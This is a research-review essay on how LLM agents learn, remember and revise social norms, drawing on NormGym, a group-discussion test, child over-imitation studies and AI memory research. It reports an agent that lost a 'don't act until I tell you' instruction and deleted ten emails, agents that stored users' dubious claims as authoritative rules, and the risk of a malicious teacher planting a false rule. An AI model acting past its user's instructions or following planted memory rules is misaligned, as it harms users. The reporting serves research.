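The human figure of 88.0% is based on the best result for each of 25 norms. Fifty people each attempted two norms, so about four people tried each one. Li and colleagues used the best results to check that people could solve the tasks, and they say they weren't trying to estimate average human ability.

The best of four attempts can be much better than a typical one. Suppose that a person either masters a norm or fails completely, and has the same chance p with every norm. The chance that at least one of four people succeeds is

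$$1-(1-p)^4$$

which equals 0.88 when p is about 0.41. On this simple model, an average person would score below Opus 5. The real average could be higher or lower, but the published figure does not show that people are better at NormGym than the best LLM. Opus 5 also had only one attempt at learning each norm, and its best of four would surely beat 55.3%.

NormGym is also easier for a newcomer than a care home. Its sanctions are immediate, certain and applied to the right agent. There is only one norm, and it never changes. With a red cross, the model also doesn't have to work out whether a reaction is a sanction. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, designed a test in which the model must work this out. Scripted members of a group chat follow a hidden norm, give the model chances to break it, and express disapproval in the conversation when it does.

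LLMs may be poorly prepared for communities where people often ignore breaches of norms. Világgazdaság's *Harctérre küldenénk az AI-t, de egyelőre még az emberi viselkedés alapvető mintázatait* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a study by Sunny Rai, Jinyi Kuang and colleagues. They asked people and six LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, how others would react to 450 breaches of norms. All six models predicted more disapproval, gossip and avoidance than people did, especially where people expected bystanders to do nothing.

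A learner with this bias will treat silence as stronger evidence against a norm than it is. Suppose staff object to a fifth of the breaches of a norm, but a robot assumes that they object to four-fifths. If the robot sees three breaches pass without comment, it should reduce its odds that the norm exists by about half. Instead, it will divide them by 125, and may start breaking the norm itself. NormGym cannot reveal this mistake, because every breach there gets a cross.

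In two hundred steps, the newcomer may also see many crosses and hundreds of compliant moves before the tests begin, which is far more than one event. Li and colleagues do not report how many sanctions a model needs before its guess is right. No learner could identify some of the norms from one sanction, because five door norms are still possible after the first cross at the bottom door. Wynn and colleagues found poor overall performance in a different test with arbitrary norms, so the difficulty is not limited to NormGym's grid, but neither result measures one-shot learning.

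Li and colleagues did not test the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. GPT-6 Astra scored about twice as high as Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard setup, so it may also do considerably better in the café. However, ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a player can learn a norm by seeing someone else punished for breaking it.

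## Telling an enforced norm from a habit

A newcomer who copies everything the others do will follow most of the group's norms but also pick up everybody's habits. Suppose the new care worker sees a colleague knock twice on the medicine cupboard before opening it. Staff may expect each other to knock so that nobody standing behind the door gets hit. Or the colleague may have a habit of knocking, may have knocked to loosen a door that sticks, or may have bumped the door by accident.

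Seeing one knock does little to help the worker tell a norm from a habit or a sticky door, because all three make a knock likely. They differ in what else the worker should expect to see.

| Explanation | Do other staff knock? | What happens if someone doesn't? |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Yes | Someone may object |
| Personal habit | Not usually | Nothing |
| Means to an end | Yes | The door stays shut |
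| Accident | No | Nothing |

Watching more people will rule out personal habits and accidents, but it won't distinguish a norm from a habit that everyone happens to share, like brushing one's teeth in the morning. For that, the worker has to find out how people react when somebody skips the action.

### Why children copy needless steps

Children often copy what they see before working out which parts are norms and which are habits. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* describes an experiment by Horner and Whiten, who showed chimpanzees and three- to four-year-old children how to get a reward from a box. When the chimpanzees could see that some of the steps did nothing, they left those steps out, but the children copied them anyway. This is called over-imitation, and psychologists disagree about its cause.

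Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, attribute overimitation to a mistaken causal belief. On their account, a child who sees an adult deliberately act on an object takes the action to be part of how the object works. The child then finds it hard to leave the action out, even under time pressure or after a direct warning. Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007) describes one of their tests. The researchers first taught children to ignore an adult's unnecessary actions. The children then watched adults use unnecessary actions to get a toy turtle out of a box, and copied them when it was their turn.

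*Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal learning*, by Kenward, Karlsson and Persson, gives the rival explanation that a child might know a step does nothing and still think it is part of how the task is done. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) point out that such a child should expect everyone to include the step and regard leaving it out as a mistake. The three-year-olds who corrected a puppet after seeing a single action behaved this way.

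Asking children what they think of the action is more informative than the warnings, which don't settle the question because a child who believes in a rule might also follow it after a warning. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of the children over-imitated at least once, and older children did so more. Children who copied an action also tended to rate it as more irrational, which is hard to explain if they copied it because they thought it necessary.

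Other evidence favours Lyons and colleagues, at least for some tasks. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites a study in which children copied a useless action less when the adult used one tool for that action and another for the useful action. Using the same tool for both may make the useless action look useful. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment also over-imitated, without interacting socially with the person they copied. Its authors think that causal theories may explain this better than social ones. One causal theory is that people copy everything at first and drop the useless parts as they gain experience.

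A third explanation, set out in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, is that children copy people to be like them and belong to their group. Setting also matters, since *Watch me* (2026) reports that telling preschoolers how something "should be done" affected their over-imitation only in the lab.

All three kinds of learner copy the same step after one demonstration, but different evidence would change their minds. A child who wrongly believes the step is needed to open the box has to see the box open without it, while a child who believes the step is a norm has to see somebody skip it without anyone objecting.

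Children can also be selective about what they copy. Wynn and colleagues cite *Rational over-imitation* (2016), in which Keupp, Bancken and colleagues found that preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying meant a material loss. This counts against the strictest causal account, because a child who thought a step was necessary would have to accept the loss. It fits the idea that children weigh a possible norm against what they would lose by following it. However, children aged four to six will give up stickers to copy a sequence of actions that looks like a ritual, while ignoring one that doesn't.

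### A discussion group that ignores rule-breakers

Wynn and colleagues tested whether LLM agents can make the same distinction. Three agents discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two are insiders, both running on GPT-5 Nano, that know the group's norm and follow it. The third is a newcomer that does not know the norm and runs on Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model than the leading ones. After giving their first answers, the agents read each other's reasoning and revise their own over three rounds. The insiders share their reasoning with the newcomer only if its last message followed the norm. Otherwise they reply "No response."

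The newcomer has a good reason to learn the norm, because reading the others' reasoning improves its answers. But nothing in the refusal indicates what was wrong with its message.

The 48 norms concern the wording or layout of a message. Thirty-eight are ordinary formatting instructions, such as including a smiley, ending with "(end)" or writing exactly three paragraphs. The other ten use invented words. One requires every message to begin with "gramblix", and another requires "plok" in place of "therefore".

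The newcomer works through 50 questions, or up to 150 rounds of discussion, so the test gives it far more than one chance to learn. It mostly watches the insiders talk to each other at first, and mostly takes part later.

In the simplest version, the newcomer has only a memory of its last ten discussions, including what it wrote and what the others replied. This memory-only newcomer rarely followed the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, which edits each of the newcomer's messages before the others see it and can run on a stronger model. They tried four designs of this module.

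| Module | Evidence it uses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Past conversations | Edits the message to match the patterns in them |
| Infer + Edit | Conversations in which insiders follow the norm | States the norm in a sentence or two, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Insiders' conversations, and messages that the insiders refused | Looks for the simplest rule that explains the difference |
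| Theory of Mind | Insiders' messages and the newcomer's own | Guesses what each insider believes and enforces, then states a rule |

The modules helped a great deal, but the results depended on the model and the norm. Across the four designs, newcomers followed the norm 68.5% of the time when the module ran on Gemma 4 31B, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the most reliable design, at 61.4%. Infer + Edit reached 63.3% with Gemma but only 5.9% with Qwen, probably because a wrong statement of the norm spoils every later message.

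Newcomers were best at adding a single symbol or phrase (60.8%) and poor at using a word an exact number of times (17.2%). Some differences were unrelated to difficulty. With Direct Edit, Qwen began its messages with "gramblix" 62.0% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the norm.

More elaborate social reasoning made little difference. On six of the norms, the Theory of Mind module running on Qwen succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its task also included inferring what the insiders thought of the newcomer. The gap is well within the margin of error.

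Wynn and colleagues conclude that an agent needs some structure for learning norms in addition to memory. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the modules also come with hints. The instructions for the memory-only newcomer never mention a norm. They tell it to find constructive ways of restarting the discussion if the others won't engage, which sounds like advice to be friendlier. The instructions for three of the modules say to look for a hidden rule, and those for Direct Edit say to match the others' style. In the group-chat test by Winiarek and colleagues, a hint of this kind improved most models without any module. A fairer baseline would have the same memory plus one sentence saying that the group may have a norm.

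The instructions also handicap some modules. The Contrastive module's instructions limit the model to plain text without special characters, although more than a dozen of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. The Theory of Mind module's instructions require the model to ignore message length, which is unhelpful when the norm is to write fewer than 30 words.

### Copying the habits too

In the experiments so far, anything distinctive about the insiders' messages was likely to be the norm. In the next experiment, Wynn and colleagues gave individual insiders habits that nobody enforced. For example, if the norm is to include a smiley, one insider might also write in lower case and the other might use a lot of exclamation marks. A newcomer that understands the group should copy the smiley and ignore the habits.

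The newcomers also copied the habits. Those that followed the norm best also over-imitated most, and many copied a habit more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, over-imitated somewhat less.

The last comparison sounds worse than it is, because a message counts as over-imitation if it contains any of the habits. Suppose a newcomer reproduces each distinctive feature of the insiders' messages half the time, and that there is one norm and three habits. It will follow the norm in 50% of its messages and copy at least one habit in 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. This newcomer does not prefer habits to norms. It just can't tell them apart, which is what Wynn and colleagues accuse the models of. (One of the habits was using the word "side", which a newcomer might also do without copying anyone.)

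Copying a habit may be sensible when it does little harm. For example, if four features each have a 0.25 probability of being the norm, and missing the discussion is 20 times as bad as adding a pointless symbol, the newcomer should include any feature with a probability above 0.05, which means all four.

However, the rules the modules wrote suggest that they were not just being cautious. In one case the norm was to include a lightning bolt, and the insiders habitually used a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module concluded that every message must contain all four. It also invented purposes for them, with the lightning bolt marking paragraphs and the star marking secondary points in lists. In another case the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module wrote a rule that required only "velmish", which was a habit.

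Direct Edit has trouble telling norms from habits partly because it instructs the model to make the message consistent with the patterns in past conversations, and those patterns include the insiders' habits. Infer + Edit has trouble for a different reason: it learns from insiders who are following the norm, so it has no refused messages to compare with theirs.

Wynn and colleagues then gave copying a disadvantage, as Keupp and colleagues had done with children. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the insiders long-winded habits. One was to open with a Shakespearean sonnet, and another was to open with 26 alliterative sentences, one for each letter of the alphabet. At seven words each, those sentences would take up 182 words and leave 18 for the answer.

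The newcomers followed the norm much less and got more questions wrong with almost every combination of module and model. Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests, fell by more than half on both measures. A selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. Wynn and colleagues take these results as evidence that the newcomers kept copying and ran out of words.

That reading is plausible, but lower scores are only indirect evidence of copying. The long habits also fill the conversations the module learns from, and a lightning bolt is harder to notice among 26 alliterative sentences than among a few lines of reasoning. A newcomer could therefore miss the norm even if it wrote no alliterative sentences. Testing a newcomer that already knew the norm, with the same limit and the same long-winded insiders, would help separate the two explanations. The comparison with children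 is also loose, since no child has taken this test.

### A better result in NormGym

Li and colleagues ran a smaller test of the same ability in their simulated café and got a more encouraging result. They chose eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly, both in the café and in new layouts, and repeated the test with a distracting habit that all the other agents shared and nobody punished. The habit was leaving by the same door when the norm concerned how agents move, and pausing after every step when it concerned access or the use of shared places.

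GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never named the distractor as the norm, though both distractors would have been reasonable guesses. The pausing agents, for example, appeared to be obeying another of NormGym's 50 norms, that nobody may move on two turns in a row.

The model did worse on two norms that banned a particular door. In one of them, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the other agents' habitual pauses, and missed the ban on the bottom door. It did not infer that pausing was itself the norm.

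The two experiments differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict each other.

| | Discussion group | NormGym |
|---|---|---|
| Models that infer the norm | Mostly small or mid-sized ones, such as Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Choice of norms | Not limited to ones the model had learned | Eight that the model had already learned perfectly |
| Who has the habit | Individual insiders | All the other agents |
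| Sanction | The insiders ignore a whole message | A red cross marks the offender on the step of the offence |
| What counts as failure | Copying any habit | Breaking the norm or not finishing the task |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than the ones that ran the modules, and this may be the whole explanation. Nobody has run GPT-5.6 Sol on the discussion test or Gemma 4 31B on the distractor test, so the two papers can't show how much the choice of model matters.

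The choice of norms also favours GPT-5.6 Sol. The test shows that a habit usually doesn't disrupt learning that was going well, but it doesn't show how a habit affects learning of the norms that the model finds hard, which are most of them. None of the eight norms tested was about queueing. But choosing norms with perfect scores can also exaggerate the harm, because some of those scores may have been lucky. The model might have lost one or two of them in a repeat without any distractor.

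An agent in NormGym that copied the pauses would take longer to reach the door but could still get a perfect score, so what GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about the norm is better evidence that it recognised the distractor as irrelevant. Li and colleagues found that 41% of the spurious rules Claude Opus 5 wrote down when no habits had been planted concerned zones or regions of the room. The simulated agents take efficient routes, so some parts of the room may stay empty because they are on nobody's way, and an observer could easily mistake that for a rule.

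The type of sanction may matter most. If the newcomer in the café walks two steps in a row and gets no cross, it has direct proof that the others' pauses are not compulsory. It runs this test dozens of times without meaning to. In the discussion group, a newcomer that ignores the insiders' habits but has not yet found the norm gets the same refusal as before. Any feature missing from its message could explain the refusal, so the newcomer cannot rule out the habits as requirements until it gets the norm right at least once.

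On the other hand, habits in the discussion group vary between individuals, so a careful observer can notice that one insider never uses a star and still gets answers. In the café, every other agent has the habit, so a newcomer can learn that it is optional only from its own behaviour.

### Would the sanction have followed anyway?

To identify what caused a sanction, a learner has to compare what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should check whether the group would still have sanctioned a response if it had lacked a particular behaviour. When the norm requires something, the learner checks the reverse, such as whether the group would still have refused a message if it had contained a lightning bolt.

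For a required behaviour X, the quantity that matters is

$$\Delta_X = P(\text{sanction} \mid \text{X left out}) - P(\text{sanction} \mid \text{X included})$$

with everything else about the situation held the same. In the discussion group, Δ is 1 for the norm and 0 for a habit, provided the rest of the message is acceptable. How often people do X doesn't appear in the formula, and this is why copying common behaviour cannot replace the comparison.

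The newcomer that saw a lightning bolt, a star, "side" and "velmish" in the insiders' messages could find out which were enforced norms and which were habits by sending four messages of its own.

| Message | Lightning bolt | Star | "Side" | "Velmish" | Reply | Possible requirements left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No | Refused | 15 |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Answered | 15 |
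| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Answered | 3 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | No | Answered | 1 |

After the first message, the group might require any one or more of the four features, which makes 15 possibilities. The second message gets the newcomer into the discussion but rules out none of them. A newcomer that keeps sending messages like this one will follow the norm without learning what it is. The third message drops two features and still gets an answer, so neither is required. The fourth shows that the star isn't required either.

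The newcomer could also learn this by watching, without risking a refusal. Suppose one insider writes a message with a lightning bolt and a star, and the other writes one with a lightning bolt, "side" and "velmish". If they answer each other, neither the star nor the two words can be compulsory for everyone, which leaves only the lightning bolt. The newcomer learns as much from this one exchange as from sending all four messages, so a learner that makes the right comparison can sometimes separate a norm from three habits in one shot.

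The Theory of Mind module was instructed to look for features that every insider's message contained and the newcomer's lacked. If the insiders kept to their individual habits, this instruction should have ruled out the star, "side" and "velmish", but the module listed all three. It has no labels showing who wrote which message, and it summarizes its observations in several stages, so it may have lost the detail that one message had no star.

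The Contrastive module compares messages from insiders, whom the group accepts, with messages from a newcomer, whom the group refuses. The newcomer lacks the insiders' habits as well as their norm, so the two sets of messages differ in both. It would be better to compare two messages that differ in only one respect, or the newcomer's own accepted and refused messages.

Imitation still helps the newcomer. Its first message lacked thousands of things, including every symbol it did not use, and it can narrow these to four candidates worth testing only by noticing what the insiders do. It can then use sanctions to tell which candidate is enforced. The models in the discussion group mostly stopped after copying the insiders.

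The second step is slower in a care home, because people often let a breach pass, which makes silence weak evidence, and they sometimes frown for unrelated reasons. If staff object to 20% of real breaches, and a colleague looks annoyed 2% of the time anyway, it takes about eleven silent reactions to cancel the evidence from one objection. A robot in her place would need to skip knocking many times before it could confidently call knocking a habit.

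The strength of the evidence also depends on who skips the knock. The manager may be exempt from a rule that applies to new staff, so seeing her open the cupboard without knocking is weaker evidence that knocking is only a habit than seeing another newcomer do it.

Some omissions are also too risky to test. A robot can safely leave out a fold in a napkin, but it should not stop knocking on residents' bedroom doors just to see whether anyone minds. It can instead ask a colleague, "Would anyone object if I didn't knock?", and learn from one answer how people would react to the omission, which is the missing half of the comparison.

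## Remembering a norm and revising it when it changes

Suppose a care robot asks a colleague on Monday whether anyone would object if it opened the medicine cupboard without knocking, and she says they would. If the robot runs on an LLM and starts a new session on Tuesday, the model retains nothing of her answer. In-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can use what it learned only while the input contains it. To apply the norm on Tuesday, the system must keep Monday's conversation in the input, write a note and read it back later, or change the weights.

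### Keeping the rule in the input

At every turn, the system normally passes the whole conversation so far to the model, so an early instruction stays available. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) tested whether models keep following such an instruction. A user states a standing rule, such as "every answer must have exactly three bullet points", and then asks related questions without repeating it. Zhu and Yuan checked seven models at five points between the third and twelfth turns, with 125 tests per model.

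DeepSeek-v4-Flash answered the question and kept the rule every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 62.4% of tests, and the other five models in 90% to 98%. For each failure, the researchers took a copy of the conversation and asked the model what the rule was. The models answered correctly in 70 of 79 cases.

Forgetting therefore does not explain most of these failures. Conversation length also made little difference, since the average was 90.9% at the third turn and 90.0% at the twelfth. In a follow-up with six of the models, all could restate rules about numbers after 50 turns but followed them only 79.2% of the time. Every failure involved counting something in the answer. A model that miscounts its own sentences would probably break such a rule on the first turn too. Repeating the rule just before each answer recovered 62% of the lost compliance.

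Small models have an additional problem with corrections that stay in the input. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six models became more likely to repeat a failed command once the command and its error message were in their input. They repeated it exactly on 19% of test items, mainly because the text of the command was there to copy. A small model whose input contains "Dear Margaret" followed by a reprimand might be more likely to write it again.

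Conversations also become too long to keep in full. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as the input grows, even when everything relevant is still in it. Agent systems therefore routinely replace the older part of a conversation with a summary, well before they run out of room. This process, called compaction, often loses norms. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions and found that the summaries kept about 81% of the 269 requirements users had stated. Most norms resemble instructions about how to work or what to leave alone, and the summaries lost 35.9% and 36.8% of these, compared with only 6.2% of the descriptions of what to build.

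In another of the paper's tests, the first summary dropped about one of three rules against cheating, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Each later summary builds on the one before, so nothing restores a lost rule. If every summary dropped a third of the remaining rules, about 30% would be left after three summaries.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example of the harm done when a summary of an agent's context omits an instruction. A user asks an agent to suggest emails to delete and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The summary leaves out the instruction to wait, and when the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails. The paper proposes extracting such constraints and storing them separately from the summary.

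### Writing notes and finding them again

A note-taking system picks out what seems worth keeping from a conversation and saves it as text. In a later session, it either adds all the notes to the model's input or searches for those most similar to the current request and adds only those. The model then has to follow them, just as it would an instruction from earlier in the same conversation.

Several assistants already work this way. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT originally saved memories only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember something, and these memories tended to go stale. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that also draws on past chats. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says that ChatGPT's adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, by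 OpenAI's own measurement.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the Li who led the work on NormGym), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested four memory systems on preferences that users revealed only by reacting to what an assistant did. Four simulated users each worked with an assistant for 99 sessions over four months. They had preferences about 14 aspects of its behaviour, such as whether it could act without asking first. Some preferences differed between work and private life, and each user changed a preference on five occasions, after something the assistant did turned out badly. The test tasks then forced the assistant to choose how to behave.

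| What the assistant has | Correct choices | Correct both at work and in private life | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Notes it searches (three systems) | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| One file of notes, read in full | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The correct preference | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Random choices would be right 45.2% of the time, so searching the notes was almost useless. The searches found the wrong text. The researchers inspected what reached the model and found a usable preference in only 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the single file. In one case, a user had objected to a reminder that the assistant sent without being asked, and the search later returned the reminder but not the objection. A norm learner with this fault would remember an act without remembering that it drew disapproval.

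The single file kept more preferences but often lost the context in which each applied. In 26.9% of the cases where work and private life called for different behaviour, the assistant applied the preference from one to the other. This is why it did worse than an assistant with no memory at behaving correctly in both settings.

A model may also receive a note and not act on it. In the coding tasks that Zhou and colleagues used, models given notes retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system, followed only 42.5% of a user's preferences, a smaller share than when they had every rule in their input.

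Notes about an agent's own mistakes have worked better. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes an agent that stores a lesson after it repairs a mistake. Of its repairs, 76.9% still held when it met the task a second time and 67.3% held through a third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for the same agent without stored lessons. But these tasks had a definite right result, which makes it easier to know what the lesson should be.

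### Changing the weights

A norm stored in the weights takes up no room in the input and needs no search. But training changes weights that the model also uses for other things, and a single example does little to show which other behaviour should change. Suppose the care home's LLM agent trains on one letter in which "Dear Margaret" was corrected to "Dear Mrs Lind". It may still write "Margaret" in text messages, because its only example was a letter. It may start addressing Tom as "Mr Reed", because the same weights produce every greeting. Or it may forget an earlier lesson about how to sign letters, because the training changed weights that lesson depended on.

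Researchers have measured these problems mostly with facts. In knowledge editing, a method changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. The RippleEdits test then checks whether the model also updates related facts. If an edit makes Ann the sister of Bob, for example, the model should also list Bob among Ann's siblings. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in the original RippleEdits study, methods that change weights handled less than half of these consequences, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

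*SUIT* (2025) compares its own editing method with two others, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on 100 single edits of facts about well-known subjects.

| What the model should do after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the new answer when the question uses another name for the subject | 13.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Draw logical consequences | 18.8% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| Combine the new fact with another it knows | 25.6% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
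| Keep other correct answers to the same question | 7.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep other facts about the subject | 22.0% | 59.7% | 50.0% |

With the two better methods, the model reliably stores the new fact but draws its logical consequences at most about a quarter of the time. On a second kind of combination, all three methods scored zero. *PropMEND* (2025) notes that a model can answer some RippleEdits questions by copying words from the edit, so good scores on those questions are weak evidence of understanding. An agent edited this way might recite the rule about Mrs Lind and still use her first name in a text message.

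A newcomer also has to learn many norms in succession. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught the small model Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In some runs the training text repeated each fact in two formats, and in others it contained 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences.

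After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if it had trained on repetition, and 46% if it had trained on varied examples. The original model scored 91% with the fact in its prompt, though under more lenient marking.

In a further experiment, how the model had learned a fact made no clear difference to whether it remembered that fact. Retention depended on how the researchers taught the next ten facts, and using varied examples for those raised retention by 38 percentage points. Training a robot on a new norm without varied examples could therefore damage its memory of old norms, however well it had learned them.

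Other methods that update weights in sequence cause similar forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) reports that a model taught four sets of 500 facts kept 31% of its recall of the first set after learning the other three. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a model writes its own training material from each new text, and its performance on earlier texts gradually declines.

*Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) describes a way to reduce this forgetting when only a few old examples remain. A frozen copy of the model generates new inputs from those examples and records its answers to them. Training then scales down any change to the weights that conflicts with the old behaviour. In tests with five language models, this method reduced forgetting more than existing methods did, and the models still learned the new material.

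It would not make sense to train one care home's rule into weights that thousands of homes share, even if the training worked perfectly. The home would need its own small set of additional weights, and someone would have to maintain it.

### Fast memory and slow learning

In 1995, the psychologist James McClelland and two colleagues set out the theory of complementary learning systems, which explains how people might avoid this conflict between learning quickly and keeping what they know. In this theory, a part of the brain called the hippocampus stores individual events quickly and keeps them separate. Another part, the neocortex, changes slowly and picks up what many events have in common. The hippocampus later replays events, so the neocortex can learn from a mix of new and old experiences instead of a burst of new ones that would overwrite earlier learning.

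A care worker with such a memory can recall on Tuesday that a colleague told her to knock, even though her general understanding of workplaces has hardly changed. After several jobs, she may also have learned that workplaces often have their own rules about cupboards and doors, and she will ask about them on her first day in the next job.

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) apply the theory to AI and argue that learning in weights tends to miss information that is irrelevant to the current task but useful for a later one. A robot delivering towels might read a notice about the laundry and learn nothing from it that would help when it later does the laundry. Lampinen and colleagues found that models generalised better on many such tests when they could retrieve the original experience. But the researchers used an "oracle", meaning that they arranged for the model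 to get the right experience, whereas retrieval was the step that failed in the tests by Li, Chen and colleagues.

The theory suggests that AI systems could combine notes with slow training. A robot's notes would hold the rules of one care home, which the robot needs immediately and may have to drop next month. Slow training on notes from many homes could improve the model's prior about what kinds of rules a home has and where to look for them. None of these experiments tests this combination on norms.

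### When a rule changes overnight

Suppose the robot has learned that the drinks trolley goes beside the office, and a nurse leaves it by the lift. She may have broken the rule, or the home may have changed it. Assume that staff follow the current rule 95% of the time and otherwise use the other place, and that there is a 1% chance the rule has changed since the robot last checked. One exception multiplies the odds of a change by 0.95/0.05, or 19. This raises the probability of a change from 1% to 16%, so the robot should keep its rule. A second exception by another nurse raises it to 78%, and a third to 99%.

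One exception can be enough to revise a norm if rules change often. If the robot initially put the chance that the trolley had a new place at one in six, the first exception would raise it to 0.79. A credible announcement is stronger evidence than an exception. If the manager would announce 90% of changes, and would announce one only once in a thousand times when nothing had changed, her announcement alone would raise the probability of a change from 0.01 to 0.90.

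A learner that assumes norms never change will revise them far too slowly. If it has seen 100 trolleys parked beside the office, it will need to see about 100 by the lift before it considers the two rules equally likely.

A third explanation for the trolley by the lift is that the night team has its own rule. If so, the robot should keep the old rule but limit it to the day. The robot can find out by watching where the day team leaves the trolley on Wednesday morning. Until then, it should keep the old note and add the time and the team to the new one. If the nurse left the trolley by the lift only because painters were working in the office, the robot should not store a lasting rule. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that tries to keep such temporary corrections out of long-term storage.

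Once the robot decides that a norm has changed, it has to revise every copy of it. Zhu and Yuan found that reminders help models follow a rule but cause errors when they are out of date. In 35 tests in which the user had changed or withdrawn a rule, an outdated reminder led models to enforce the old rule 74.3% of the time. When the researchers updated the reminder, this fell to zero.

A note can be stored in more than one place. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. Users may also be unable to see what an assistant has kept, and a manager cannot correct a note about the trolley if she doesn't know it exists. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of five assistants, reports that in its simplest test, the visible memories of ChatGPT, Claude and Replika showed between 25% and 40% of the personal details, while those of Gemini and Copilot showed none.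 The assistants' answers sometimes revealed details that were missing from the visible memories.

Norms may be hardest to revise when they are stored in a model's weights, because weights contain no separate entry to delete. After training on repetition, O'Neill and colleagues' model no longer answered any question about some facts correctly. Yet the sentences stating those facts typically kept about 69% of their original increase in probability. An old norm might persist in the same way, although nobody has tested whether it would affect behaviour.

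Few tests cover revising a norm. Li and colleagues kept NormGym's norms fixed and left norms that change to future work. Zhou and colleagues let their system replace old rules but tested this mainly in controlled checks, not with users who repeatedly change their minds. The best of the systems that Li, Chen and colleagues compared was right both before and after a change in only a quarter of cases.

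### Whose correction counts

The calculation about the manager's announcement depends on her having the authority to move the trolley. Authority, like a norm, has a scope. The manager can decide where the trolley goes, but not who may know about a resident's health, which is for the resident to decide. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, use a similar case, in which a woman called Karli changes her privacy wishes and tells an agent to share her health conditions with her children. Their agent checks its plans against the norms in force at the time. It should accept this change because the information is Karli's, but it should not accept the same instruction from one of her children.

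An agent also has to remember who told it something and how sure they were. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user makes a questionable claim. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and asks how to keep everything. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new chat, it writes a decluttering guide for a client that tells the client to catalogue every item.

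The researchers ran 1,600 such tasks with each of 16 models in two agent systems. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it had not. Agents may be more likely to save claims they already find convincing, which would exaggerate the note's apparent effect. But in a test with one model, a strong instruction not to save anything lowered the rate to that of runs without a note, so the notes probably cause much of the harm.

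In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had. A care robot could make this mistake if a visitor remarked that nobody minds the garden gate being open and the robot wrote down "The garden gate may stay open." The note would not show whether this was a visitor's remark or the manager's decision.

Newer models did better. In one of the two systems, GPT-5.5 relied on the claim in 70.8% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 15.2%. Editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but it reduced failures only from 36.3% to 30.3% in one system and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other.

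A malicious teacher can plant a false rule, and one-shot learning makes this easier because a single lesson is enough. The robot could wait for a second person to confirm a new rule. If one teacher in 20 is mistaken, and teachers make mistakes independently, two will give the same wrong rule at most once in 400 times. But waiting for confirmation offers little protection against people who work together, and it means the robot no longer learns from one event.

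The robot could reserve this caution for rules that could do serious harm if they were wrong. If a visitor says that the garden gate must stay shut, the robot can obey immediately, because a mistake would only inconvenience people. If the visitor says the gate may stay open, the robot should ask a member of staff first, because a confused resident could wander off. False prohibitions will accumulate under this policy, so a member of staff would have to check the robot's notes now and then and delete the rules that nobody recognises.
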